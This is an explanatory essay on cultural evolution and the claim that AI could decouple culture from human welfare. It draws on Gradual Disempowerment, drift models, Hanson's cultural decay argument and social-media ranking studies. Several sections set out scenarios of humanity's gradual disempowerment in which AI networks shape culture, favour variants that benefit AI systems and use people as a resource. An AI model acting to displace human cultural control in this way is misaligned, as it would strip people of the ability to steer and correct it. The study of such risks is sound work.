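# Cultural evolution, machine culture and the claim that AI will separate culture from human welfare

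## The claim that AI will separate culture from human welfare

Cultural evolution is change over time in what people learn from one another, such as languages, recipes, farming methods, religious beliefs, songs and moral rules. The scientific field of that name took shape between the 1960s and the early 1980s, when biologists and anthropologists began to describe this change with the tools of evolutionary theory. They treated a culture somewhat like a population of animals. A culture contains different variants, people pass them on, and some become common while the rest dwindle.

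In the 2020s, a number of AI researchers used ideas from the study of cultural evolution to warn about AI. Until now, every belief and custom has had to pass through human minds, and customs that ruined their followers tended to vanish with them. AI systems now write stories, answer questions and choose what people read. The researchers argue that as these systems take over more of this work, ideas could spread for reasons unrelated to human welfare, and faster than people can correct the results. This separation claim predicts decoupling, a weakening of the link between how well an idea spreads and how well the people who hold it fare.

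### Culture as an evolving system

In the study of cultural evolution, culture means information that affects how people behave and that they get from others through teaching, imitation or other social contact, rather than from their genes or their own trial and error. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, two founders of the field, limited the definition to what people acquire from other members of their species. *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) refers to "other individuals" instead, and uses the term machine culture for culture that machines generate or mediate. Strictly read, the older definition would exclude a phrase that someone picks up from a chatbot, while the newer one includes it.

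A cultural variant is a belief, practice, word, story or value that people learn from others and that has alternatives. A host is a person, or by extension an AI system, that carries a variant and can pass it on. Culture evolves because it has variation (different variants exist side by side), transmission (they pass from one individual to another) and selection (people adopt, keep or pass on some more than others). Brinkmann and colleagues find all three in Europe between 1300 and 1600. Gunpowder from China added new variants, Gutenberg's press changed transmission, and a new enthusiasm for Classical ideals changed selection. A variant can also become common without selection, either because people happen to copy it more accurately than its rivals or through random drift, which is chance in copying that favours no variant.

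In *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher at Charles University in Prague, uses Black Forest cake as an everyday example. The cake exists in many versions, which cooks learn from one another. Some versions do better because they taste better, some because they use local ingredients, and some because the recipe is easy to pass on. Since Instagram, a cake that photographs well may also have an advantage, even if it does not taste the best. No cake recipe runs to millions of words, uses the notation of quantum field theory or is deadly to the cook, because recipes have only ever spread through people and are therefore limited by human memory, attention and survival.

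### The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*

The main statement of the separation claim is the culture chapter of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). (A conference version appeared the same year as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.) *Gradual Disempowerment* asks how humanity could lose control of its future without machines suddenly seizing power. It argues that the economy, culture and the state serve human interests tolerably well at present, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen it fail, but it would no longer hold if machines did the work and the thinking.

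Proponents of the claim compare cultural evolution to natural selection, which often produces some animal welfare as a side effect. Pain helps an animal avoid injury, and pleasure in eating keeps it fed. Similarly, cultural variants such as craft skills, money and methods of settling disputes have spread partly because the communities that held them prospered. Others have spread through coercion or by exploiting psychological weaknesses.

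The printing press spread culture, the video camera helped to create it and web analytics tracked it, but people remained indispensable. The authors argue that AI is the first technology that could gradually replace human thought in every role it plays in culture. They expect people to let this happen because an AI companion can supply patience and affection that many people cannot easily get from others, and because AI systems produce songs, essays and lessons cheaply and to individual taste. Once much of public life runs through such systems, people who avoid them will be at a disadvantage, and parts of culture might become as hard to take part in without an AI intermediary as a court case is without a lawyer.

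The chapter's argument rests on theory and examples. It contains no formal model and no data on how far culture has already moved. It lists measurement as future work and suggests tracking, for instance, what share of widely consumed content people still create.

### Five premises

Kulveit and colleagues number their paper's overall claims but make their argument about culture in running prose. That argument can be divided into five premises.

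1. Cultural selection favours variants that spread, whether or not they serve human welfare.
2. Until now variants have needed living human hosts, in communities that last, and this need has limited the harm they could do.
3. AI systems can create variants, pass them on and select among them.
4. Selection by AI systems favours traits unrelated to human welfare.
5. The resulting change will outrun people’s ability to correct it.

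Premise 1 is weaker than it may sound. It means only that a variant can spread without benefiting people, and it leaves open how closely spread and welfare are linked in practice. Helping people is one way a variant can spread, and perhaps the most common. Kulveit and colleagues hold that long-lasting harmful patterns usually offer some benefit in return.

Premise 2 combines the fact that variants have always needed people, which is hard to dispute, with the explanation that this need limited harm at two levels: a variant had to offer individuals some appeal, and if it badly weakened the community that held it, it risked disappearing when that community lost out to others. Kulveit's standard case is the cattle-killing prophecy of 1856 among the Xhosa of southern Africa, a belief that led to mass starvation and then died out. The authors call the protection imperfect, and their own examples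 of variants it failed to stop include ideologies that led people to suicide and genocide. So whatever the limit was, it fell far short of ensuring human welfare.

There is already good evidence for premise 3 if "can" means "can take part in". Brinkmann and colleagues match existing machines to each process: image generators create new combinations of old ideas, chatbots pass on knowledge, and recommender systems, the software that ranks posts and products for each user, select what people see. In most of these cases a person is still involved, writing the prompt or deciding whether to share the result. Premise 3 could also mean that machines can create, transmit and select culture with no person involved, which is a much stronger claim.

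Premise 4 is the most speculative. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems might favour variants that are easy for AIs to understand or transmit, or that benefit AI systems. Their one extended example is Sydney, an erratic chatbot persona from 2023 that later models could easily reproduce, and they grant that it did little harm.

The premise also leaves out the fact that people select the machines. Developers train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, and customers choose among rival products. If selection by machines partly reflects human choices, its results are unlikely to be wholly unrelated to what people want. But what people rate highly isn't always good for them, and Brinkmann and colleagues tentatively conjecture that training on human feedback could spread highly believable myths.

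One reader of Kulveit's essay objected that ideas which no longer need people have no evolutionary reason to harm them, and that their spread might be unrelated to human welfare rather than opposed to it. That seems right, but culture can decouple from human welfare without working against it. Getting from decoupling to serious harm requires a further premise, for example that cultural variants which draw money, attention or energy away from people spread better than those that don't.

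Premise 5 is about relative speed. Kulveit and colleagues describe how societies slowly grew wary of spam email, online radicalisation and social media addiction, and they call these habits of caution cultural antibodies. They expect AI to produce subtler versions of the same dangers before people have learned to recognise them. They do not estimate how fast the change will happen or how fast people will learn.

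### Two versions of the claim

The chapter contains two arguments that are easy to run together, and they do not rest on the same premises.

In the acceleration version, people remain the hosts. AI systems add computing power to the search for variants that people find appealing, much as companies already test two versions of a headline on readers and keep the one that draws more clicks. Kulveit and colleagues say this would be dangerous “even if selection pressures remained human-centric”. A faster search could find the weak points of human psychology more efficiently. It could refine conspiracy theories and absolutist moral doctrines into forms that spread better, displace customs that took centuries to balance competing interests, and leave people less time to develop resistance.

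This version needs premises 3 and 5, and also premise 1, because what appeals to people must be able to differ from what is good for them. It doesn't need premise 4, because human tastes still determine which variants are selected. The limit described in premise 2 still applies and makes the worst outcomes less likely, because a variant that destroys its hosts also destroys itself. It is uncertain how reassuring this is. The limit has worked partly through the failure of whole communities, which is slow and harmful, and it requires other communities that did not adopt the same variant.

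In the replacement version, variants no longer depend on people. AI systems write for other AI systems, learn from them and choose among their outputs, so a variant could persist whatever happened to its human followers. Kulveit compares this to a pathogen that no longer depends on the species it harms. The argument requires premise 2, because losing a safeguard matters only if the safeguard had some effect. It also requires premise 4 and the strong sense of premise 3, in which no person is needed anywhere in the chain. Premise 5 is also relevant, but speed matters less here because even a slow change could go uncorrected if people had lost the influence to correct it.

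Much of what is happening now falls between the two. When a recommender system filters the videos a teenager sees, people are still the hosts, but a machine does part of the selecting. Kulveit and colleagues expect more of this, with human writers and musicians adapting their work to AI audiences as some already adapt it to ranking algorithms. In such cases, premise 4 may hold to some degree while the limit in premise 2 still applies.

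Different evidence would count against each version. Evidence that machine selection tracks human welfare fairly well would undermine the replacement version but not affect the acceleration version. Evidence that people correct harmful ideas quickly would weaken the acceleration version most.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two levels of severity, relative and absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, human culture may flourish more than ever and still become marginal. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than in the past but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them. People would get their news, entertainment and much of their company through AI systems, and human creators would work in niches or direct machines that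 did most of the making. Kulveit and colleagues do not consider this obviously bad in itself, but they worry that people would have far less power to steer what came next.

The chapter describes two forms of absolute disempowerment. People might become irrelevant to a culture that has moved beyond their understanding and no longer benefits them. Or the culture might become actively harmful, with networks of AI systems shaping most of what people know and using them as a resource in contests that humans can barely follow. Ideologies hostile to humans have always needed enough humans to sustain them, and the chapter argues that they could do more harm if AI systems could sustain them instead.

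These descriptions are abstract, as a reader of Kulveit's essay complained, and Kulveit replied with examples. People might hand their resources to AIs because they believe AIs are humanity's rightful successors, or plug themselves into machines that supply constant pleasure and stop caring about anything else. A culture might gradually restrict human autonomy in the name of preventing harm. The reader accepted the examples but didn't find them alarming, answering that people already use their resources badly by their own standards, and that someone who gives up a fortune because of an AI-made ideology is an extreme case of this. Much of the disagreement depends on how many people would be affected. A few such people would harm themselves, but if most of the population did the same, few would be left to object.

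### Deliberate guidance, and whether people would notice

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that culture has had another tie to human welfare besides its dependence on human hosts. Unlike genes, culture is something people can think about. They teach, criticise, moderate what others publish and promote some values over others. This is a large concession, because if people can reject a harmful variant before it ruins anyone, losing the older limit does not by itself produce the predicted outcome, and the argument depends much more on premise 5. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments could safely take over the task of rejecting harmful variants, because a state with the power to decide which culture is acceptable would also have great power over how its citizens understand the world.

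*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) extends the claim by describing a process in which AI systems gradually displace people from producing, selecting, passing on and contesting culture, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they can no longer recognise that this has happened. Because culture shapes what people want, they would experience the change as a change of taste and would never feel the loss that might make them resist.

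Kulveit agrees, and expects that disempowerment “will probably feel fine”. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this kind of scenario is sociologically naive. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and omit the opposing feedback that arises when people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. His examples are the Luddites' machine-breaking in 1811 and 1812 and, more recently, hunger strikes against AI development and strikes in the creative industries over the use of AI. He concedes that current protests are too small to halt AI's spread.

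His examples show that people resist when a technology overturns their lives. They are weaker evidence against Sahoo, because the Luddites and the striking writers were defending their livelihoods, and workers know when their wages are under threat. People might not notice a slow change in what they value. But Sahoo offers no test of his position, and if people's contentment can count as a symptom of capture, it is hard to say what a population that had freely changed its mind would look like.

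## What counts as drift, and what counts as a host's interest

A population that AI systems had captured might look much like one that had freely changed its mind. To tell them apart, an observer would need to know what kind of process had changed the culture and whether its people were better or worse off. Writers on AI are often vague about the process, and many call it drift. Kulveit and colleagues warn that societal systems "might drift further from providing what humans want". *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) discusses the ethics of "AI-mediated cultural drift".

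### Three meanings of cultural drift

Suppose that over thirty years, the usual bedtime of children in a town becomes two hours later. "Cultural drift" could refer to three different explanations for this change.

One is random drift. Parents copied other parents more or less at random, and by luck they copied the ones who set late bedtimes a little more often. If the same thirty years were repeated, early bedtimes might become more common instead.

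The economist Robin Hanson uses "drift" in a different sense. On his account, towns full of tired children used to do badly, and neighbouring towns replaced or absorbed them. Towns no longer fail for such reasons, so nothing keeps bedtimes stable. They might change at random, or return to whatever hours children keep when nobody stops them.

The third explanation is directed change, in which something systematically favours late bedtimes. An app that ranks videos by how long people watch might promote the ones that keep children awake. Bedtimes would then get later wherever the app was popular.

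The separation claim needs directed change. Random drift favours nothing, so it gives no reason to expect culture to become steadily better at exploiting people or serving machines. The claim's phrase "unrelated to human welfare" can mislead because it sounds like chance, but a process can be unrelated to welfare and still push hard in one direction, as the app does. Hanson's version is closer to premise 2, the idea that harmful variants used to disappear along with the communities that held them. If that limit has weakened, directed change becomes more dangerous, but a weaker limit doesn't cause directed change. Hanson also thinks the weakening began well over a century ago, long before AI could have contributed to it.

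### The neutral model of random copying

Population geneticists developed an exact theory of random drift for genes. Neiman (1995), in *Stylistic Variation in Evolutionary Perspective*, used it to explain changes in the decoration of prehistoric pottery from Illinois. He argued that some decorations became common or rare only because of who happened to copy whom.

In *Random drift and culture change*, Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004) describe a simple form of the model with N people, each of whom has one variant, such as a first name or a pottery motif. At each step, N new people replace them. Each newcomer usually copies someone chosen at random from the previous step, but with a small probability m, the innovation rate, invents a variant nobody has had before. Geneticists call the model neutral because no variant is better than another.

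Alex Mesoudi's programming tutorial *Model 1* simulates an even simpler case with two variants and no innovation. When 100 people copy one another for 200 generations, the shares swing widely and one variant may vanish. With 10,000 people the shares hardly move, so a variant that starts at 20 per cent stays near 20 per cent.

Without further innovation, one variant must eventually take over, because a lost variant never returns. Each person in the starting population is equally likely to hold the variant that spreads to everyone. In a population of N people, a new variant with a single holder therefore has a 1/N chance of taking over. *Rates of cultural change and patterns of cultural accumulation in stochastic models* (Aoki, Lehmann and Feldman, 2011) applies this to hunter-gatherers, for whom the probability is 0.04 in a band of 25 and 0.008 in a community of 125.

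In the long run, new neutral variants replace old ones at the same rate, m, in small and large populations. A population of 1,000 has ten times as many potential inventors as one of 100, but each invention is a tenth as likely to take over, so the two effects cancel.

Population size does affect diversity. Take two people at random and trace back whom each of them copied, and whom those people copied in turn. At each step back, the two lines meet in the same person with probability 1/N. With probability of about 2m, one of the lines instead reaches somebody who invented a variant. The two people share a variant if the lines meet before either reaches an invention, and the probability of that is approximately

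(1/N) / (1/N + 2m) = 1 / (1 + 2Nm).

With m = 0.001 and N = 1,000, this gives 1/3, or 0.33. With N = 100, it gives 1/1.2, or 0.83. Cutting the population to a tenth makes two strangers two and a half times as likely to share a variant, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

For this purpose, N is the effective number of people whom others copy, which can be far smaller than the number of people alive. Aoki and colleagues examine a case in which all newcomers copy one teacher for as long as the teacher lives. The teacher's inventions take over about half the time (a probability of 0.52 in a group of 25 and 0.504 in a group of 125). Anyone else's invention takes over with a probability of 0.02 or 0.004, respectively, and the group becomes very uniform. They warn that their assumptions are extreme and that readers should use the numbers only for comparison.

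This matters for AI because millions of people may take phrases, recipes or advice from a handful of chatbots. If they do, the neutral model predicts less variety even if the chatbots favoured none of these over others and harmed nobody. Less variety may still be a loss, because it leaves a population with fewer alternatives to fall back on, but it is not enough to show that culture has separated from human welfare.

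### How well random copying fits real culture

First names are the best-known test. Hahn and Bentley (2003), in *Drift as a mechanism for cultural change*, found that the popularity of American baby names followed a similar pattern in every decade of the twentieth century. A few names were extremely common and a great many were rare. The distribution followed a power law, meaning that the share of names fell by a constant factor with each tenfold rise in popularity.

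Bentley and colleagues found the same kind of pattern in a sample of 6.3 million people from the 1990 US census. The exponent of the power law was 1.93 for women's names, so the number of names at a given frequency fell by a factor of about 85 when the frequency rose tenfold. For men's names the exponent was 1.73 and the factor about 54. Under the neutral model, the difference arises because parents invent new names for girls more often than for boys. The sample contained 4,275 women's names and 1,219 men's names. Bentley and colleagues used the ratio of those numbers to predict that the exponents for baby names would differ by 0.13, and the actual difference was 0.14.

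This is an impressive prediction from very little information, but it doesn't prove that parents choose at random. Parents have reasons for their choices, but those reasons may differ so much between families that they cancel out. Bentley and colleagues also point out that when selection favours first one variant and then another, the results are often indistinguishable from those of a neutral model.

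They also distinguish neutral variants from an unconstrained trait. The names in use may be equally good even if some names a parent could imagine would be worse, because people may have rejected the bad ones before anyone counted. By the same reasoning, a survey of a society's current customs could miss a strong filter against harmful ones.

The model is sometimes most informative where it doesn't fit the data. Bentley and colleagues found that citations of American patents didn't fully fit, and suggested that this was because the law obliges applicants to cite relevant earlier patents. *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds* (Herzog, Bentley and Hahn, 2004) found that random drift accounted for the overall distribution of breeds in the United States in each of fifty years, but not for some large changes in the popularity of particular breeds. Those changes need another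 explanation, such as fashion.

### Hanson's argument that culture is decaying

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson compares cultural evolution to driving. A driver can stay on the road if the car isn't too fast, the road isn't too winding and the steering responds in time. He argues that a culture, similarly, stays adaptive only if there is enough variety and selection to keep up with changes in its surroundings and with its own internal drift.

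He says these conditions held three hundred years ago, when the world had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, all reluctant to change. Their surroundings changed slowly because the human population doubled only about once in a thousand years. War, famine and disease were frequent, and neighbours soon replaced a culture that had gone wrong.

Since then every condition has worsened. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years. The peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and the world's elites then came to share a single culture. People admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival. Cultures hardly ever die, and the main selection pressure left is the difference in birth rates between them, which takes centuries to have much effect.

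Hanson limits the argument to norms that individuals find hard to change on their own, such as what earns a person status. He accepts that technology and business practices, which individual firms can vary, still improve at a record rate. He thinks falling fertility is the clearest sign of decay. With less confidence, he also lists rising mental illness, drug addiction, complicated laws and overspending on medicine and education. He expects small, fertile religious groups such as the Amish to inherit the world in a few centuries. They have been doubling about every twenty years, and three hundred years at that rate would multiply their numbers by about 33,000.

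The argument relies heavily on an analogy with biology. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, a forum reader's reconstruction of a talk Hanson gave in 2024, begins with the premise that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same holds for cultures. But unlike a species, which cannot adopt another's genes at will, a society can copy a neighbour's schools or laws without dying out first. So there may still be a good deal of selection even when few cultures die out.

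Hanson also calls two different processes drift. One is a random walk away from customs that used to work. The other is a predictable return to the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel and democracy, and less war, work and religion. Random drift doesn't produce a predictable return, which requires a lasting human inclination that farming societies had suppressed. The return looks more like what biologists call evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait that suited one environment does badly in another.

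Some of his readers interpret the same trends as people dropping norms that were irrational or no longer necessary. *Our Big Oops* contains no test that could settle whether they are right. It offers a mechanism, a list of troubling trends and a projection, but most of the trends have other plausible causes.

Hanson's view of AI is almost the reverse of the separation claim. He suggests that human-level AI could add to the selection pressure on culture, but only if AIs were free to develop cultures independently of human ones, which is the kind of independence Kulveit and colleagues fear. They disagree partly about what culture should be good for. Hanson wants cultures that last, and competition among AI cultures might produce them whether or not it benefited people.

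### A variant that spreads although it kills

Aoki and colleagues analysed a model that shows how different directed change is from random drift. In one version, newcomers prefer novelty, so each looks at a few people and adopts the new variant if any of them has it. They compared this with random copying for variants that raised, lowered or didn't affect their holders' risk of death. The table gives the probability that a variant with one initial holder takes over a population of 125, where newcomers who prefer novelty look at four people.

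| How newcomers learn | Holders die about 11% faster | No effect on deaths | Holders die 10% more slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one person at random | 0.0000002 | 0.008 | 0.10 |
| Adopt the new variant if any of four people has it | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Under random copying, the deadly variant has about one chance in five million of taking over, because its holders die before enough people copy them. When newcomers favour novelty, it takes over nearly three times in four, almost as often as the variant that saves lives. Its holders still die, but too slowly to stop the spread.

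The result supports premise 1, which holds that variants can spread whether or not they are good for people. This can happen without machines if the bias in how people learn is strong enough. The model's preference for novelty is much cruder than any real one, and its population never shrinks, because a newcomer replaces each person who dies. A real community that lost enough members might collapse or give up the practice.

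### Three yardsticks for a host's interest

The variant in the table is plainly bad for the people who hold it. Most real cases are less clear, and whether a change counts as harmful can depend on which of three standards one applies.

Biologists call a cultural variant maladaptive if it lowers its hosts' survival or reproduction, whether or not they value it. Births and deaths are easier to measure than happiness. This standard also connects to a long dispute that Rogers (1988) described in *Does biology constrain culture*. He wrote that most social scientists would agree that natural selection shaped the ways people learn, but that they disagree profoundly about whether this keeps culture within important limits or hardly restricts it.

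In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, and they set aside whether the system is ethical or just. What people want can mean what they choose (revealed preference) or what they tell a survey they would like (stated preference).

Welfare is how well people's lives go for them, including their health, happiness, relationships and freedom from suffering. Philosophers disagree about how to define it. Some think it consists in getting what one wants, though they usually mean what a person would want if well informed. People can want things that are bad for them, such as cigarettes.

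The yardsticks often give different results. Small families reduce reproductive success, but many couples want them and may live better for it. By Hanson's standard, the peasant cultures of three hundred years ago were in good order because war, famine and disease kept eliminating the cultures that failed, but those conditions were terrible for the people living under them. He lists less war among the ways modern people may be returning to the life of foragers, yet less war obviously improves welfare.

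Hanson's answer to people who don't care about reproduction is that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants their descendants to achieve anything needs those descendants to exist. This is a good reason to care about survival as a means, but it has less force for people whose hopes don't depend on descendants. Ideas can also outlive a family by winning converts. Hanson himself feels the conflict between standards. In a passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he says that his culture's songs, stories and festivals bring him to tears, but that he has come to see that culture as broken.

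Preferences seem a natural measure of whether people are losing control, but they are hard to use because, as Sahoo pointed out, culture shapes what people want. A generation that grows up on short videos might find novels dull. It would have lost something valuable by its grandparents' preferences but not by its own. If AI systems shaped the new taste, asking people whether they are satisfied would partly measure how effectively those systems had shaped it.

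A change of values can be an improvement even if the people who held the old values would have resisted it, so simply trusting the older preferences isn't a solution. Many people who grew up with slavery or arranged marriage defended them, and their descendants are glad that those views lost.

Researchers can partly address this problem by asking people what they want before a new influence reaches them and again afterwards. They can also tell people how their tastes were formed and ask whether they still endorse those tastes, or look at outcomes that depend less on taste, such as sleep, illness or the number of friends a person can call on. None of these tests is decisive, but a change that looked bad on all of them would be hard to dismiss as a mere difference in values.

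### Measuring spread against what people want

Two studies of social media compared how well something spreads with what the people involved say they want. Each found a gap, but the two gaps have different causes.

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on TikTok and Instagram with college students, who had a financial incentive to answer truthfully. Economists normally value a product by how much a user would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. By this measure, the platforms made students better off. But the measure ignores the harm a popular platform does to people who aren't on it, who may miss invitations, jokes and news. When Bursztyn and colleagues counted this harm, the overall value became negative. Large shares of active users would have preferred the platform not to exist.

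An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a student's social life is worth 100 if nobody uses the platform, 90 if everybody does, including her, and 70 if she alone stays away. If everybody else uses it, joining is worth 20 to her, so she joins and would want payment to leave. The practice spreads because it makes life worse for those who refuse it, and she and everybody else who feels as she does end up 10 worse off than if the platform had never existed.

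The study is useful evidence that popularity can diverge from preference even when each person chooses sensibly and isn't deceived. Good individual judgement therefore wouldn't fix the problem, and only a collective decision to leave would. However, the study covered only students and two platforms, and it measured what people want rather than their health or happiness.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined selection by a machine, Twitter's ranking algorithm, which picked posts by predicting whether a user would reply, share or linger. Platforms have a commercial reason to rank this way because most rely on advertising and earn more when people stay longer, as ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains.

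In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user what each post expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it. This design separates the algorithm's influence from the user's choice of whom to follow.

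The results are in standard deviations, which measure how much posts normally differ from one another. The algorithm's posts were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations, more partisan by 0.24 and more hostile to the other political side by 0.24. After reading them, users felt worse about their political opponents. Users liked the algorithm's selection very slightly better overall, by 0.06, but liked its political posts less than the recent ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it.

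The algorithm was better at holding attention than at giving people what they said they wanted, and for political posts it did worse at the latter than showing the newest posts first. The gap is real but small. Across all posts, the algorithm still slightly favored the ones people said they wanted.

Milli and colleagues also tested selecting posts by users' stated preferences. From the roughly twenty posts each person had rated, they built a list of the ten that person most wanted. This list was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it removed posts by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common. Giving people what they asked for would have made their feeds more pleasant and possibly more one-sided, which may not be good for them or for anyone else.

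The study captured a single moment, so it couldn't show whether the effects last. Its participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changes to the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on how hostile users felt towards the other party. But those experiments couldn't detect a slower effect, in which people learn to write whatever the algorithm rewards.

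Newer work suggests that the gap persists but is not inevitable. 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports research by Ziv Epstein and others, who found that the algorithm of X (formerly Twitter) put engagement above everything else. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and people who post extremely often. Over two months, the researchers analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content, and they enjoyed the platform as much as before. If that holds up elsewhere, platforms could weaken the selection of harmful material without driving people away.

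### Telling decoupling from chance and from ordinary change

To show decoupling, researchers would first have to rule out chance. A variant's popularity at one moment is weak evidence, because random copying also produces a few huge successes. The direction of change across several communities is more informative. Suppose ten separate communities each start with the same two variants, equally common. Under random drift, each community is equally likely to move towards either variant, so the chance that all ten move towards one chosen in advance is one in 1,024. If all ten did, something was probably favouring that variant.

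The communities must be separate, though. Bentley and colleagues found almost identical patterns of decoration on pottery from several Neolithic settlements in a German river valley, although they had expected the patterns to differ because the settlements differed in size. The simplest explanation was that potters copied one another across the whole valley, so that the settlements formed a single population. Likewise, if the inhabitants of a thousand towns all consult the same chatbot, the towns might count as only one test.

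AI could also change the number of sources and the rate of innovation at the same time, but the formula 1/(1 + 2Nm) assumes that both have been steady for long enough to reach a balance. Kandler and Shennan (2013) developed a neutral model that allows both to change. Comparison with such a model would help to separate selection by machines from the loss of variety that comes merely from having fewer sources.

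Evidence of selection would not show whether AI was responsible. In *Technohybridism*, an account of how machine-written phrases enter ordinary language, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) insist on separating the change that machines cause from the change that would have happened anyway. Languages and tastes were changing before chatbots existed, so a before-and-after comparison proves little without a similar group that has less exposure to AI, or an experiment that assigns people to different systems.

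The last step is to measure how the hosts fare, by a standard chosen before anyone sees the results. Researchers would need to follow many variants, record how far each one spreads and what happens to the people who adopt it, and repeat these measurements as machines do more of the selecting. Decoupling would appear as a declining correlation between how far variants spread and how well their adopters fare. A single comparison like that of Milli and colleagues can show a gap between two ways of ranking, but not whether the gap is growing. If people exposed to AI changed their tastes in a consistent direction while their health, friendships and satisfaction held up as well as everyone else's, that would be directed change without decoupling.

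## How harmful practices spread among people: dual-inheritance theory

Premise 1 allows variants to spread whether or not they serve human welfare. There is a biological reason to doubt that the variants that spread can differ much from those that serve welfare, which Boyd and Richerson call the argument from natural origins, but they think it fails. In this argument, natural selection gave people the ability to learn from one another. If what they learned had usually harmed them, people who learned less from others would have left more descendants, and the ability would have declined. Culture should therefore help people survive and reproduce.

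Their reasons come from dual-inheritance theory, which treats genes and culture as two systems of inheritance that affect each other. Peoples who kept cattle for milk, for instance, evolved the ability to digest milk as adults. Two books set out the main models: *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), by Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, and Boyd and Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). Much of the theory follows from the fact that people get their genes only from their parents but can get their culture from anyone. A gene that made all its carriers childless would disappear with them, but monastic celibacy has lasted for many centuries because monks recruit other people's children.

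### Parents, other elders and peers

Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman sorted cultural learning by who teaches whom. They called learning from parents vertical, learning from other members of the parents' generation oblique, and learning from one's own generation horizontal.

Vertical learning works much like genetic inheritance. A custom that passes only from parent to child becomes rarer if it leads people to raise far fewer children, because fewer children grow up in homes where they could learn it. Parents can still teach nonsense that doesn't have this effect.

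A teacher, priest or aunt can pass on a custom without having any children, so oblique learning weakens this protection. Horizontal learning also weakens it and is much faster. A habit can pass through a dozen teenagers in a month, long before any of them becomes a parent. Most people learn in all of these ways, and the mixture depends on the subject. A child of immigrants may learn to cook from her mother and pick up her accent from her classmates.

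### Why people copy selectively, and what can go wrong

People tend to adopt some variants, or to copy some people, more than chance would predict. These tendencies are called transmission biases. Boyd and Richerson modelled several, and later researchers refined the list.

Content bias is a preference for some feature of the cultural variant itself. A taste for sugar and fat led foragers to foods that were scarce and rich in energy, so a recipe that satisfied it was usually worth learning. The same taste is less useful for choosing recipes in a town where sugary, fatty foods are cheap and plentiful. Content biases mislead people when the appealing feature no longer comes with the benefit, which can happen because surroundings change or because somebody has learned to supply the feature without the benefit.

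Success bias is the tendency to copy people who do visibly well. A new farmer who imitates the neighbour with the biggest harvest can pick up good methods without understanding them. But she can't be sure which of his habits produced the harvest, so she may copy his useless prayers for rain along with his planting dates. The neighbour may also have just been lucky. Someone who imitates a lottery winner, for example, learns to buy tickets because she doesn't notice the people who bought tickets and lost.

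Prestige bias saves people the trouble of measuring success. If experienced hunters listen respectfully to one old man, a boy can infer that the man knows something, even if the boy has never seen him hunt. The bias misleads people when they defer to someone for irrelevant reasons, as when they adopt a film star's diet. It also misleads them when they pay attention to someone mainly because others do, which then attracts still more attention.

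Majority bias, or conformity, means adopting a common variant with a probability greater than its share of the population. If 60 per cent of a village plants one crop, a conformist newcomer has a more than 60 per cent chance of planting it. Conforming is often wise. Suppose each of eleven people has a 60 per cent chance of picking the better of two crops. If they choose independently, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. If ten of them instead copy the eleventh, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time, although its unanimity makes it look more reliable. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* describes the paradox that the more people rely on the opinions of others, the less those opinions are worth.

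Conformity also works against anything rare, so it slows the spread of useful new practices as much as harmful ones. Once most people follow a bad custom, conformity helps keep it in place.

Researchers disagree about where these biases come from. Those in Boyd and Richerson's tradition tend to regard them as products of genetic evolution. Scott-Phillips (2022) doubts this and points out that being prone to do something isn't the same as having evolved to do it. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, cites evidence that children acquire many of their learning strategies through experience and social interaction. If that is right, the biases are partly cultural and could change within a generation or two.

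### An illustrative condition for the spread of a costly variant

A short calculation shows how the routes and biases combine. It is much simpler than the published models, and its numbers are illustrative rather than measured.

Suppose that a small fraction p of a population carries a variant, and that carriers have a fraction s fewer children than everyone else. Each member of the next generation learns from a parent with probability v and from somebody else with probability 1 − v. Because carriers have fewer children, only about p(1 − s) of the new generation have a parent who carries the variant. Those who learn from somebody else favour the variant by b, meaning that they adopt it with probability p(1 + b) instead of p. The carriers' share of the next generation is then

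vp(1 − s) + (1 − v)p(1 + b) = p[1 − sv + b(1 − v)].

The variant becomes more common if b(1 − v) is greater than sv, or

b > sv / (1 − v).

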